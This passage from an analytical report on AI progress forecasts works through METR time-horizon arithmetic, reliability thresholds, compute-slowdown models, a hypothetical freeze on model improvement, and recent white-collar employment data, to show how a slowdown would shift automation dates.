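A recent example from mathematics shows why the gap might grow. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, many with formal proofs that a computer can check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. When mistakes are found that quickly, researchers can correct them and train on the corrections. The flaws in a research plan might not show for a year, so a developer gets far fewer chances to improve a model's planning.

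The Remote Labor Index is evidence to the contrary. Computers can't reliably judge its projects, yet the best score rose by about two logits in nine months, a faster yearly rate than METR's chart implies. Better testing conditions account for some of the rise, and the score started close to zero, where a few projects make a large difference. METR's ratings of evaluation designs also improved over the year. OpenAI's researchers said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

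Both accounts could be right, because no common scale covers a mathematical proof and a research plan. Models may be improving at open-ended work, but improving faster at verifiable work. Progress on open-ended work matters more for automation, but researchers measure it less well. METR has rated its judgement tasks for too short a time to show a trend, and human judges are expensive. If progress on open-ended work stopped in 2027, employers might notice before any benchmark showed it.

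## How forecasts turn a capability curve into automation dates, and what a slowdown does to them

To put a date on automation, a forecaster must estimate how capable models are now, how fast they are improving and how capable they must be to do the work. The date also depends on how many tasks make up a job and how reliably a model must do each one. A slowdown changes only the speed of improvement, but it delays automation more when the requirements are stricter, because models then have further to go at the lower speed.

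### From a doubling time to a date

For METR's time horizons, the usual calculation is

T = D × log2(H* / H0)

where H0 is the current horizon, H* is the horizon the work requires, D is the doubling time and T is the wait. The logarithm counts the doublings between the two horizons. Going from 24 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours is a factor of about 83, or 6.4 doublings, which takes 23 months at 3.6 months each.

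The latest figures, which Faisal reported from METR's November update, are a horizon of about a working week (40 hours) and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Estimates of such long horizons are uncertain, so the table uses starting horizons of both 40 and 24 hours. It shows how long from December 2026 models would take to reach a horizon of a working year.

| Doubling time | Starting from 40 hours | Starting from 24 hours |
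|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 20 months (August 2028) | 23 months (November 2028) |
| 3.6 months at first, each doubling 20% longer than the last | 32 months (August 2029) | 40 months (April 2030) |
| 7 months | 40 months (April 2030) | 45 months (September 2030) |
| 12 months | 68 months (August 2032) | 77 months (May 2033) |

Starting from 24 hours instead of 40 delays the date by three to nine months, while lengthening the doubling time from 3.6 to seven months delays it by about 20 months. METR's original paper, in the version titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), also makes the point that the doubling time matters more than the starting horizon in long-range forecasts. Its example starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 and a doubling time of 218 days. Reaching a working month of about 167 hours takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release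 in December 2024, which puts the date in autumn 2029.

Horizons have since grown much faster than in that example. Starting from 40 hours, models would reach a working month around the beginning of 2029 even if a severe slowdown lengthened the doubling time to twelve months now. That is still earlier than the 2025 extrapolation implied, though the comparison is loose because METR has changed its tasks.

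A longer doubling time delays the date, but a ceiling can also prevent models from ever reaching the threshold. Suppose the horizon starts at 24 hours, doubles every 3.6 months at first and follows a sigmoid. With a ceiling of 4,000 hours, models reach 2,000 hours in 27 months, compared with 23 without a ceiling. With a ceiling of 2,200 hours they take 35 months, and with one of 1,900 hours they never get there. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance to a ceiling below the threshold can't give an average date, because the average would include an infinite wait. The median still exists, but it moves later, to the date by which models have reached the threshold in 62.5% of the cases where the ceiling is above it.

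The formula also treats every doubling as an equal step. The data that Nguyen and Fithian analysed can test this only up to about 30 hours, and a working year is 67 times as long.

### How reliable a model has to be

Few employers would accept the 50% success rate that METR uses for its headline horizon. In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall by b each time the task length doubles. For GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was about a fifth of its 50% horizon, b was about 0.6. Requiring a success rate p instead of 50% therefore adds about ln(p / (1 − p)) / 0.6 doublings of the horizon to the wait.

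| Required success rate | Extra doublings | Extra wait at 3.6 months per doubling | At 7 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | none | none | none |
| 80% | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 28 months |
| 95% | 4.9 | 18 months | 34 months | 59 months |
| 99% | 7.7 | 28 months | 54 months | 92 months |

If an employer wanted 99% success on work that takes a person a year, models starting from 24 hours would need 14 doublings. Those doublings would take a little over four years at the current pace, about eight years at seven months per doubling, and 14 years at twelve months per doubling.

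The 99% row is the least certain because it extends a curve far beyond the data it was fitted to. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. It says that estimating one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. If the 80% horizons are a tenth of METR's figures, as David Moss argues, an employer who needs an 80% success rate would have to wait another 3.3 doublings.

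The required success rate varies with the kind of work. A comment in the discussion of *METR Time Horizons* suggests that it should be higher when users can't easily check the result or when failure would do serious damage. Programmers can use a fairly unreliable agent because they can run tests and restore a backup, but a commander can't test a military operation first or undo it afterward. By this reasoning, a slowdown would delay automation least in programming and similar work, where people can easily catch and undo mistakes.

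### Disagreement about the threshold

Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automating a given kind of work, and forecasters have revised their estimates by large factors. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*, had assumed that automating software engineering required an 80% horizon of three years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lowered that requirement to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. The change removes 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast date earlier by about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 19 months if it doubles every twelve.

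A second case suggests that the threshold for some effects is much lower than expected. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* guessed that companies would double the speed of their internal research when models reached horizons of about six months of work, or 1,000 hours. In November, METR's investigators estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, while the best measured horizon was about 40 hours. The guess was too high by a factor of 25, or 4.6 doublings, which would take 17 months at the current pace. The real error may be smaller, because Anthropic's internal models are stronger than its public ones and METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain.

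Models start further back outside software. METR expects their horizons to span several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work. If the horizon in some occupation is 100 times shorter than in software, models need another 6.6 doublings to catch up, which would take an extra 24 months at the current pace and 80 months at a twelve-month doubling time. Even within software research, Naam found a 33-fold gap between benchmarks and OpenAI's own work. That gap would mean a delay of 18 months at the current pace, 35 months at a seven-month doubling time and five years at a twelve-month one.

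### From tasks to a job

According to METR, an eight-hour time horizon would not let AI take over jobs, even though many people work eight-hour days. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score.

Combining many tasks into a job also makes failure more likely. Suppose a job has 20 steps a week and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If its failures are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of a fully correct week is 0.95^20, or 36%. To get the whole week right 90% of the time, the model needs about 99.5% on each step. Going from 95% to 99.5% raises the log-odds by 2.35 logits, which takes 3.9 doublings of the horizon at 0.6 logits per doubling. That would take 14 months at the current pace, 27 months at a seven-month doubling time and 47 months at a twelve-month one.

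The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model tends either to pass every attempt at a task or to fail every attempt. If a model likewise either could or could not do a particular kind of job, its chance of a correct week would be close to 95%. The true figure should lie between 36% and 95%. METR's curve is also evidence against independence. If mistakes occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 50% chance on an eight-hour task would have a 25% chance on a 16-hour task and a 0.4% chance on a 64-hour one. With b at 0.6, the curve gives 35% and 14% instead. Some of the difference arises because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, but success still falls more slowly with length than a constant error rate implies.

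Human checking changes the result more. If a person catches and fixes nine out of ten mistakes, a model that gets 95% of its steps right ends up with 99.5% correct, and the week's work succeeds 90% of the time. Without the checker, reaching that success rate would take 3.9 doublings.

The checker's time determines how much labour this saves. Suppose a job has 20 steps a week, each of which would take a person two hours to do and 15 minutes to check. Checking takes five hours a week, and redoing the one step in 20 that fails takes about two more, so one person could cover between five and six such jobs. In this example, most of the work is automated long before any job runs without people, and a slowdown mainly lengthens the period in which the checker is needed. Mistakes that are hard to spot would reduce the saving.

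Results on real work suggest that the human share is still large. Hong reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee, although those two models lead its capability index.

### Forecasts that expect progress to speed up

The AI Futures Project has made the best-known forecasts of rapid automation. Its milestone for programming is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the April 2026 update, Kokotajlo's median date for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The dates moved partly because of the lower threshold. They had also adopted METR's revised tasks, added newer models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling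 time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).

The simple formula gives a later date than theirs. The 80% horizon of the best models is probably about eight hours, a fifth of the 50% horizon, and a working year is eight doublings away. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there in 29 months, in May 2029. They would get there in 2028 only if the doublings became shorter. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, models would need about 20 months and reach a working year in August 2028. If each took 10% longer, they would need 41 months and reach it in May 2030. Small disagreements about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down therefore move the date by nearly two years.

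If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of doublings fits within 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite by December 2029. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would have an infinite horizon because it could complete tasks of any length. With a constant doubling time, the horizon always stays finite, so forecasters who expect AGI by a particular date must either assume faster-than-exponential growth or choose a finite horizon that they regard as good enough.

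By August the AI Futures Project was looking for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons. It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons should grow. They added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It extrapolates the uplift minus one, so when that quantity doubles, an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3 after a second doubling and 5 after a third. Another method uses AI companies' revenue. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

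After METR published its estimate for Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated it into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

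Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extension of models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI carries out | Late 2027 |
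| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Only the full model includes the effect of further automation on the pace of research, and it gives the earliest date. The others all extend recent growth, much of it measured at one company, so they are not independent of one another. A mistake in METR's estimate or in Anthropic's own figures would affect several of them.

An earlier exercise by the same group shows that a slower pace delays a scenario's later events more than its earlier ones, which lengthens the intervals between them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI went from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the pace, that period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A July note raised the estimate to about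 75%, which by the same arithmetic gives August 2027 to the end of 2028.

### Forecasts for ordinary work and the economy

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Matthias Mertens and colleagues asked workers to judge AI's output on thousands of text-based tasks from their own occupations, instead of using software benchmarks. On tasks that take people three or four hours, models produced acceptable work about 50% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend lasts, they expect success rates of 80% to 95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, where success means work of minimally sufficient quality.

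Mertens and colleagues found that success rates fall only gradually as tasks get longer. The horizon formula works badly on such data. If the log-odds of success fell by only 0.1 per doubling of task length instead of 0.6, a gain of one logit would multiply the horizon by about 1,000 without making the model much better at any single task. They forecast success rates instead, so an employer still has to decide what rate is enough.

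Economists use estimates for individual tasks to forecast effects on the whole economy. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the share of tasks that AI will take over profitably by the average cost saving. It estimates that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that firms will find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With average savings of around 15%, productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade.

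The calculation doesn't use a capability curve. Acemoglu took the exposed share from a study of what 2023 models could plausibly do, so the forecast already resembles one that assumes models stop improving. Continued progress would raise both the share of tasks automated and the savings on each. If firms profitably automated half of all tasks and saved 30% on each, the same multiplication would give 15%. Disagreements with Acemoglu are therefore often about the share of tasks, which depends on future models, and much less about the economics.

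In GATE, a model that Epoch AI published in 2025, investment buys compute, compute and better methods raise the share of tasks that AI can do, and the extra output pays for more compute. A slowdown early in this loop carries through the rest of it. Suppose each further tenth of tasks required ten times more effective compute. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, AI would become able to do another tenth about every ten months. If it grew only threefold a year, because compute had stopped growing and only methods were improving, each tenth would take about 25 months. The economy would also produce less extra output to invest in the meantime, which would delay later tenths further.

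Neither kind of model predicts when particular jobs will disappear. Firms also take time to adopt a technology, so its economic effects would lag behind capability even if progress never slowed.

### What slower compute growth would do

The most direct study of a slowdown is by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute. Better methods come from experiments, and the number of experiments depends on compute. After a short adjustment, methods improve in proportion to the growth of experimental compute. This leads to

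growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises for each 1% of effective compute, and λ/β is the percentage by which methods improve for each 1% of experimental compute. All growth rates are logarithmic. The constants in front don't change, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. If compute had been growing fourfold a year and the horizon doubling every seven months, a fall to twofold compute growth would lengthen the doubling time to 14 months.

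Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of this on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same methods. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after they also adjusted for the larger models having been trained on too little text for their size. They inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They don't regard the evidence as decisive, because it comes from only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

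They then used OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on compute. Growth in that spending stays near its old trend until about 2028, then slows. In that projection, models reach 50% success on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% success seven years later than the trend implies.

A slowdown delays later milestones more, because a smaller share of the growth needed to reach them happens before it begins. The table applies the same reasoning to METR's latest horizon, assuming that models start at 40 hours and that the doubling time doubles two years from now.

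| Milestone | Doublings needed | Wait if growth starts at 3.6 months per doubling, without and with the slowdown | Wait if growth starts at 7 months, without and with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month at 50% | 2.1 | 7 and 7 months | 14 and 14 months |
| Working year at 50% | 5.6 | 20 and 20 months | 40 and 55 months |
| Working year at 80% | 8.0 | 29 and 33 months | 56 and 87 months |
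| Working year at 99% | 13.3 | 48 and 72 months | 93 and 162 months |

If growth continues at the current pace, models will pass the two easier milestones before the slowdown begins. The four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues calculated for one-month tasks is therefore probably out of date, because they started from the old seven-month trend, but their point about stricter thresholds still holds.

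The strict link between compute and horizons is more doubtful. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the horizon began growing much faster in 2024 without a matching rise in compute growth, because RL brought early gains for little compute. The theory assumes that both grow at constant rates, so it did not allow for such a jump. Horizon growth could also slow while compute kept growing, for example once those gains run out.

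Whitfill and colleagues also leave research labour, human or AI, out of their main model. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve methods so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. An appendix adds labour. Suppose methods respond one-for-one to research effort and labour has a 55% weight in that effort, as in Ryan Greenblatt's formula. If labour and compute had been growing at the same rate, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth to 64% of its old rate, not 50%. If AI also doubled the growth rate of research labour, horizon growth would fall only to 91%. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic makes these milder cases more plausible than they were in 2025.

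The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) sets out four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. A rough way to compare such paths is to convert them into time horizons for December 2030, again starting from 40 hours and using illustrative doubling times that do not come from the OECD. A complete stall leaves the horizon at 40 hours. A twelve-month doubling time gives 640 hours, or about four working months, and a seven-month one gives about 4,600 hours, or a little over two working years. A 3.6-month doubling time gives more than 400,000 hours, or 200 working years, which is too long to make sense as the length of a single task. The results vary so widely that a forecast for 2030 means little unless it states which path it assumes.

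### Which dates move most

The next table shows each kind of forecast recalculated with progress at half its pace from December 2026 onwards. The calculation for Mertens and colleagues extends a straight line in log-odds through their two success rates. The calculation for the superhuman AI researcher doubles the remaining wait given by the straight-line method of Lifland and colleagues.

| Forecast | At the current pace | At half the pace |
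|---|---|---|
| Horizon of a working month at 50% | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| Horizon of a working year at 99% | End of 2030 | End of 2034 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, straight-line method | July to September 2027 | March to July 2028 |
| Success on three- to four-hour text tasks in autumn 2029 (Mertens and colleagues) | 93% | 87% |
| 99% success on the same tasks | 2033 | 2040 |
| Productivity gain over ten years (Acemoglu) | 0.7% | About the same |

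The same slowdown delays nearby milestones by months and distant ones by years. Both effects appear in the workers' ratings. Halving the pace lowers the 2029 figure by only six percentage points, which an employer with human checkers might hardly notice, but it delays near-perfect work by seven years. Acemoglu's figure barely changes because it doesn't assume better models, so it would change much more if progress continued than if it stopped.

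In forecasts with a feedback loop, a slowdown can do more than delay the dates. In the AI Futures Project's full model, better AI speeds up research, and a slowdown that weakened this loop would remove the acceleration as well as delay its start. The straight-line method in the table does not account for the lost acceleration.

The forecast that AI may be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 is the most vulnerable to a slowdown. At the current pace, the longest time horizon at the start of 2028 would be about 490 hours, or three working months, at 50% success on software tasks. At half the pace, it would be about 140 hours. Automating all white-collar work would presumably require much longer horizons, far higher reliability and equal ability outside software, so the forecast already depends on progress becoming much faster during 2027 and would probably be wrong even if the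 current pace continued.

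## Automation that would continue if models stopped improving

If no developer ever released a better model than the best ones available in December 2026, employers would still automate more work for years, because they use only part of what those models can do. Most of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, for example, had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity. The amount of automation still to come from those models therefore matters to anyone who relies on a forecast.

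### What a freeze would stop

People often mean different things by a freeze. In the strict sense, the models' weights stay fixed, but engineers could still make the models cheaper to run and write better software around them, and firms could still learn which work to give them. In a looser sense, researchers stop finding new training methods, but developers keep applying the old ones to new data, so a model could still learn to prepare tax returns or draw up hospital rotas.

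Cheaper computing, reorganised offices and changes in the law would bring firms closer to the limit of what models can do, while better software and extra training would raise that limit.

### What a lower price would change

The Remote Labor Index results give a way to work out the effect of price alone. Claude Fable 5 did 15.8% of the freelance projects acceptably, using up to $150 of computing on each, while a freelancer charged about $600. Suppose a client tries the model on every project first, spends $20 checking the result, and hires a freelancer whenever the result is poor. The client avoids the $600 fee 15.8% of the time, saving an average of $95 per project, but pays for the computing and checking every time.

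| Computing cost per project | Client's average saving per project |
|---|---|
| $150 | −$75 |
| $75 | $0 |
| $15 | $60 |
| $0 | $75 |

If chips did 1.4 times as much work per dollar each year as the year before, the computing cost would halve in about two years, and the client would break even with the same model. But the saving could never exceed $75, an eighth of the freelancer's fee, because the model would still fail at five of every six projects. Cheaper computing would also make repeated attempts more affordable, but their benefit is limited because a model that fails a task once usually fails it again.

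### Software, sorting and a firm's own data

Firms could get more from an unchanged model by learning which tasks it does well. Suppose a firm has 100 two-hour tasks, and that GPT-5 always succeeds on a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest, roughly the pattern METR found for tasks of this length. Suppose also that checking a result takes 20 minutes. If the firm gives GPT-5 all 100 tasks, checks every result and can use half of them, it saves 67 of the 200 hours. If its staff learn to recognise the three groups, they can skip the checks on the first, do the second themselves and check only the third. The saving rises to 89 hours, a third more.

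Someone has to do that sorting and build it into the firm's software. LinkedIn's *Building a Future of Work That Works* (January 2026) describes exponential growth in jobs such as forward-deployed engineer, a programmer who helps a customer fit AI into its daily work. It also describes AI adoption as still low and concentrated in a few functions.

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples, such as a law firm's past contracts. It changes the weights, so it would continue only in the looser kind of freeze, where weights can still change. Private data may give firms less of an advantage in fine-tuning than they assume. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, an interview with OpenAI's former research head Bob McGrew, argues that AI can now do the surveys and case studies that once made such datasets expensive, so competitors can rebuild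 them. The exception is data that customers entrust to a firm, such as their investments or preferences, which helps the firm serve them better but teaches a model no general skill. If that is right, a few developers could teach models most common office skills, and each firm would mainly have to supply facts about its own customers.

### Reorganised work, liability and trust

Automating a task doesn't remove a job until somebody rearranges the rest of the work. If ten clerks each spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week on invoices, a model that takes over the invoices frees 120 hours, as much as three full-time jobs, but those hours are spread across ten people. The firm can employ fewer people only after a manager regroups the remaining 280 hours into seven jobs, which may mean merging teams and retraining staff. Until then, the clerks have more time for other work and the payroll stays the same.

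The delay is longer in dangerous or heavily regulated work. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI in such fields spreads decades after it is invented. They describe a tool from the medical-software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

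Hospitals that remember such failures want a long record before they trust a tool. To be 95% confident that a tool makes a serious mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000, a hospital needs about 3,000 cases in a row without one. A hospital with 300 suitable cases a year would need ten years, while twenty such hospitals that pooled their records would need six months. At present a new model often replaces the old one long before such a record is complete. A freeze would remove that problem, so regulators, insurers and cautious employers might accept AI faster than they do now.

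Some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with safety. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites bans on AI-enabled legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Lawmakers could lift or tighten such limits whether or not models improved.

### The dispute over learning on the job

In May 2025, two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, discussed a freeze on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Bricken expected AI to automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stopped, because the tasks are so valuable and data on them is easy enough to collect. He thought automating them would be worthwhile even if people had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that current algorithms were sufficient, given enough data of the right kind. Both were therefore describing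 the looser freeze, in which models keep learning new work.

Douglas suggested that developers could pretrain on recordings of people's screens and then use RL with simple success signals, such as whether a website works and whether people like it. Douglas thinks long tasks can be easier to judge than short ones because it is obvious in the end whether a business made money.

Whether it is worth training a model for a particular kind of work depends on how many people do that work. If an occupation has 100,000 workers on $60,000 a year and a model takes over a tenth of their work, employers save $600 million a year. Spending $100 million on data and training would pay for itself in two months. With only 500 workers, the same saving per worker would total $3 million a year, and the $100 million would take 33 years to recover. The case for spending the money is therefore strong for bookkeeping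 or customer service and weak for the many duties specific to one firm.

Patel (2025) estimated that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped immediately. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. Human editors also started out imperfect, but they improved by noticing small things about what the audience liked. A model might pick up such preferences within a session, then lose them when it ended. Patel compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after the first mistake and handing notes to the next one.

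Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's essay, also doubted that a freeze would bring massive white-collar automation, but he thought fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve the podcast tasks. He argued that people learn at work much as models learn in RL, by noticing what went well and adjusting. Models are worse at this because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but he thought both weaknesses were shrinking. He added that something other than learning held models back on most useful tasks, and that in software they could not yet match a person given three hours.

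Mowshowitz's reply, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argues that once someone has worked out how to make AI do a task, the task stays automated. Users can still learn what works and copy it, even if the model itself never learns. This matters more if models stop improving than it did in 2025.

Patel returned to the question in December 2025, in an essay reposted as *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to browse the web or make financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this effort was wasted if models would soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI was not imminent if they wouldn't. He thought models might take another five to ten years to learn as well as people do. Such learning remains a research goal. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a company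 to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

By November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 because it will automate AI research. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said this was at least most of a decade away. Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still held that models contribute less at work because they lack certain learning abilities, and that people who think GPT-6 can automate all white-collar jobs are "totally wrong". The two positions are compatible because the first depends on models continuing to improve and the second is about existing models.

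The models of 2026 weaken Patel's original 25% estimate, but they don't refute his reason for it. A freeze in June 2025 would have left employers with models that could do about an hour and a half of software work, compared with about a working week now, so the estimate can't simply carry over. But METR compares agents with people who are new to a project, and experienced employees are worth more than newcomers largely because of what they have learned at the firm. A rising time horizon is therefore good evidence that models can replace a contractor for a week, but much weaker evidence that they can replace someone who has worked at the firm for three years.

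### How long earlier technologies took to spread

Kapoor and colleagues argue that AI will have its effects only as fast as people and organisations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They treat such obstacles as problems to work on, and ask whether regulators could safely make drug testing faster.

Electric power is the standard precedent. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that American factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central power station. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring, training and supervising workers.

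AI has reached users much faster. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, within two years of ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached about 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market models. But the same essay points out that most of those AI users used it rarely, so it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that a computer cost far more than a chatbot account. Some workplaces, such as OpenAI, have since begun to use AI intensively, but OpenAI's researchers build the tools, can test most of the results and don't need permission to change how they work.

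AI needs no new buildings and runs on computers that offices already own, so a 40-year delay like electrification's seems unlikely. But the slow part of electrification was redesigning work, and having the equipment already in place does not speed that up much. The effect on workers is also very uncertain. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey report, estimates that between 6 and 16 million American workers in declining occupations may need to change occupation, depending on how fast firms adopt automation and how that affects demand for labour.

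Some people expect superintelligence to eliminate such delays. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, contrasts this expectation with the decades that electricity and the internet took. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, but expects jobs to change radically. If models stopped improving, there would be no superintelligence, so this disagreement would largely disappear and the ordinary obstacles would determine the pace. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is then strongest for work that models can already do. Reorganisation would not help with the five in six freelance projects that Fable 5 fails, because the model itself is the obstacle.

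### Why job figures would reveal a plateau late

If firms adopt AI several years after it becomes capable, a plateau will not affect employment until several years after it begins. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In 2026, models can do 30% of office tasks and firms have automated 10%. After that, the share models can do either stays at 30% or, without a plateau, rises by five points a year.

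The last two columns describe two ways firms might catch up. With a fixed delay, they automate each task four years after a model can do it. With gradual adoption, they close a quarter of the remaining gap every year.

| Year | Tasks models can do without a plateau | Tasks automated without a plateau | Automated with a plateau, fixed delay | Automated with a plateau, gradual adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
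| 2026 | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 35% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| 2029 | 45% | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| 2030 | 50% | 30% | 30% | 24% |
| 2031 | 55% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| 2032 | 60% | 40% | 30% | 26% |

With a fixed delay, the share of automated tasks triples after models stop improving, and the plateau does not affect the adoption figures until 2031. With gradual adoption, the plateau first lowers the figures in 2028, but only very slightly. If employment falls by 1% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of tasks automated, and 32 million people work in white-collar sectors (roughly the American figure), the plateau would save about 80,000 jobs by 2028 and 400,000 by 2030. Economists could not detect differences that small, because their estimates of how many white-collar jobs are already missing differ by more than a million.

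The same delay makes falling employment poor evidence that models are still improving. In both versions, firms keep automating after the plateau, so offices could be cutting staff in 2030 because of models released in 2026.

### Jobs and productivity in late 2026

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the most prominent recent estimate, which comes from RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. They find that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend from 2005 to 2019 implies. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people whom firms never hired, and name AI as only one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic.

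The size of the gap depends on which trend an analyst chooses. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, extends the 2015 to 2019 growth rate of 1.9% a year and finds about 3 million jobs missing. The longer trend includes the deep recession that began in late 2007, which probably explains much of the difference. If the trend is half a percentage point a year too low, the estimate of missing jobs is about 1.2 million too low after seven years of growth since 2019.

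The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause, at least at first. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that by February, finance, information and professional services had been cutting jobs for three years, since long before recent advances in AI. In April 2023 the best model was GPT-4, whose time horizon on METR's software tasks was a few minutes. LinkedIn blamed weak hiring in January on the wider economy more than on AI, and saw no effect yet on entry-level jobs.

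Some newer evidence points to an effect on beginners. Irwin and Brown report that in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. But openings have lately increased in the fields that seem most exposed. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that the openings rate reached 4.6% in October, the highest since May 2024, led by finance and professional services. Hiring did not rise with it, so firms may be slow to fill the posts they advertise.

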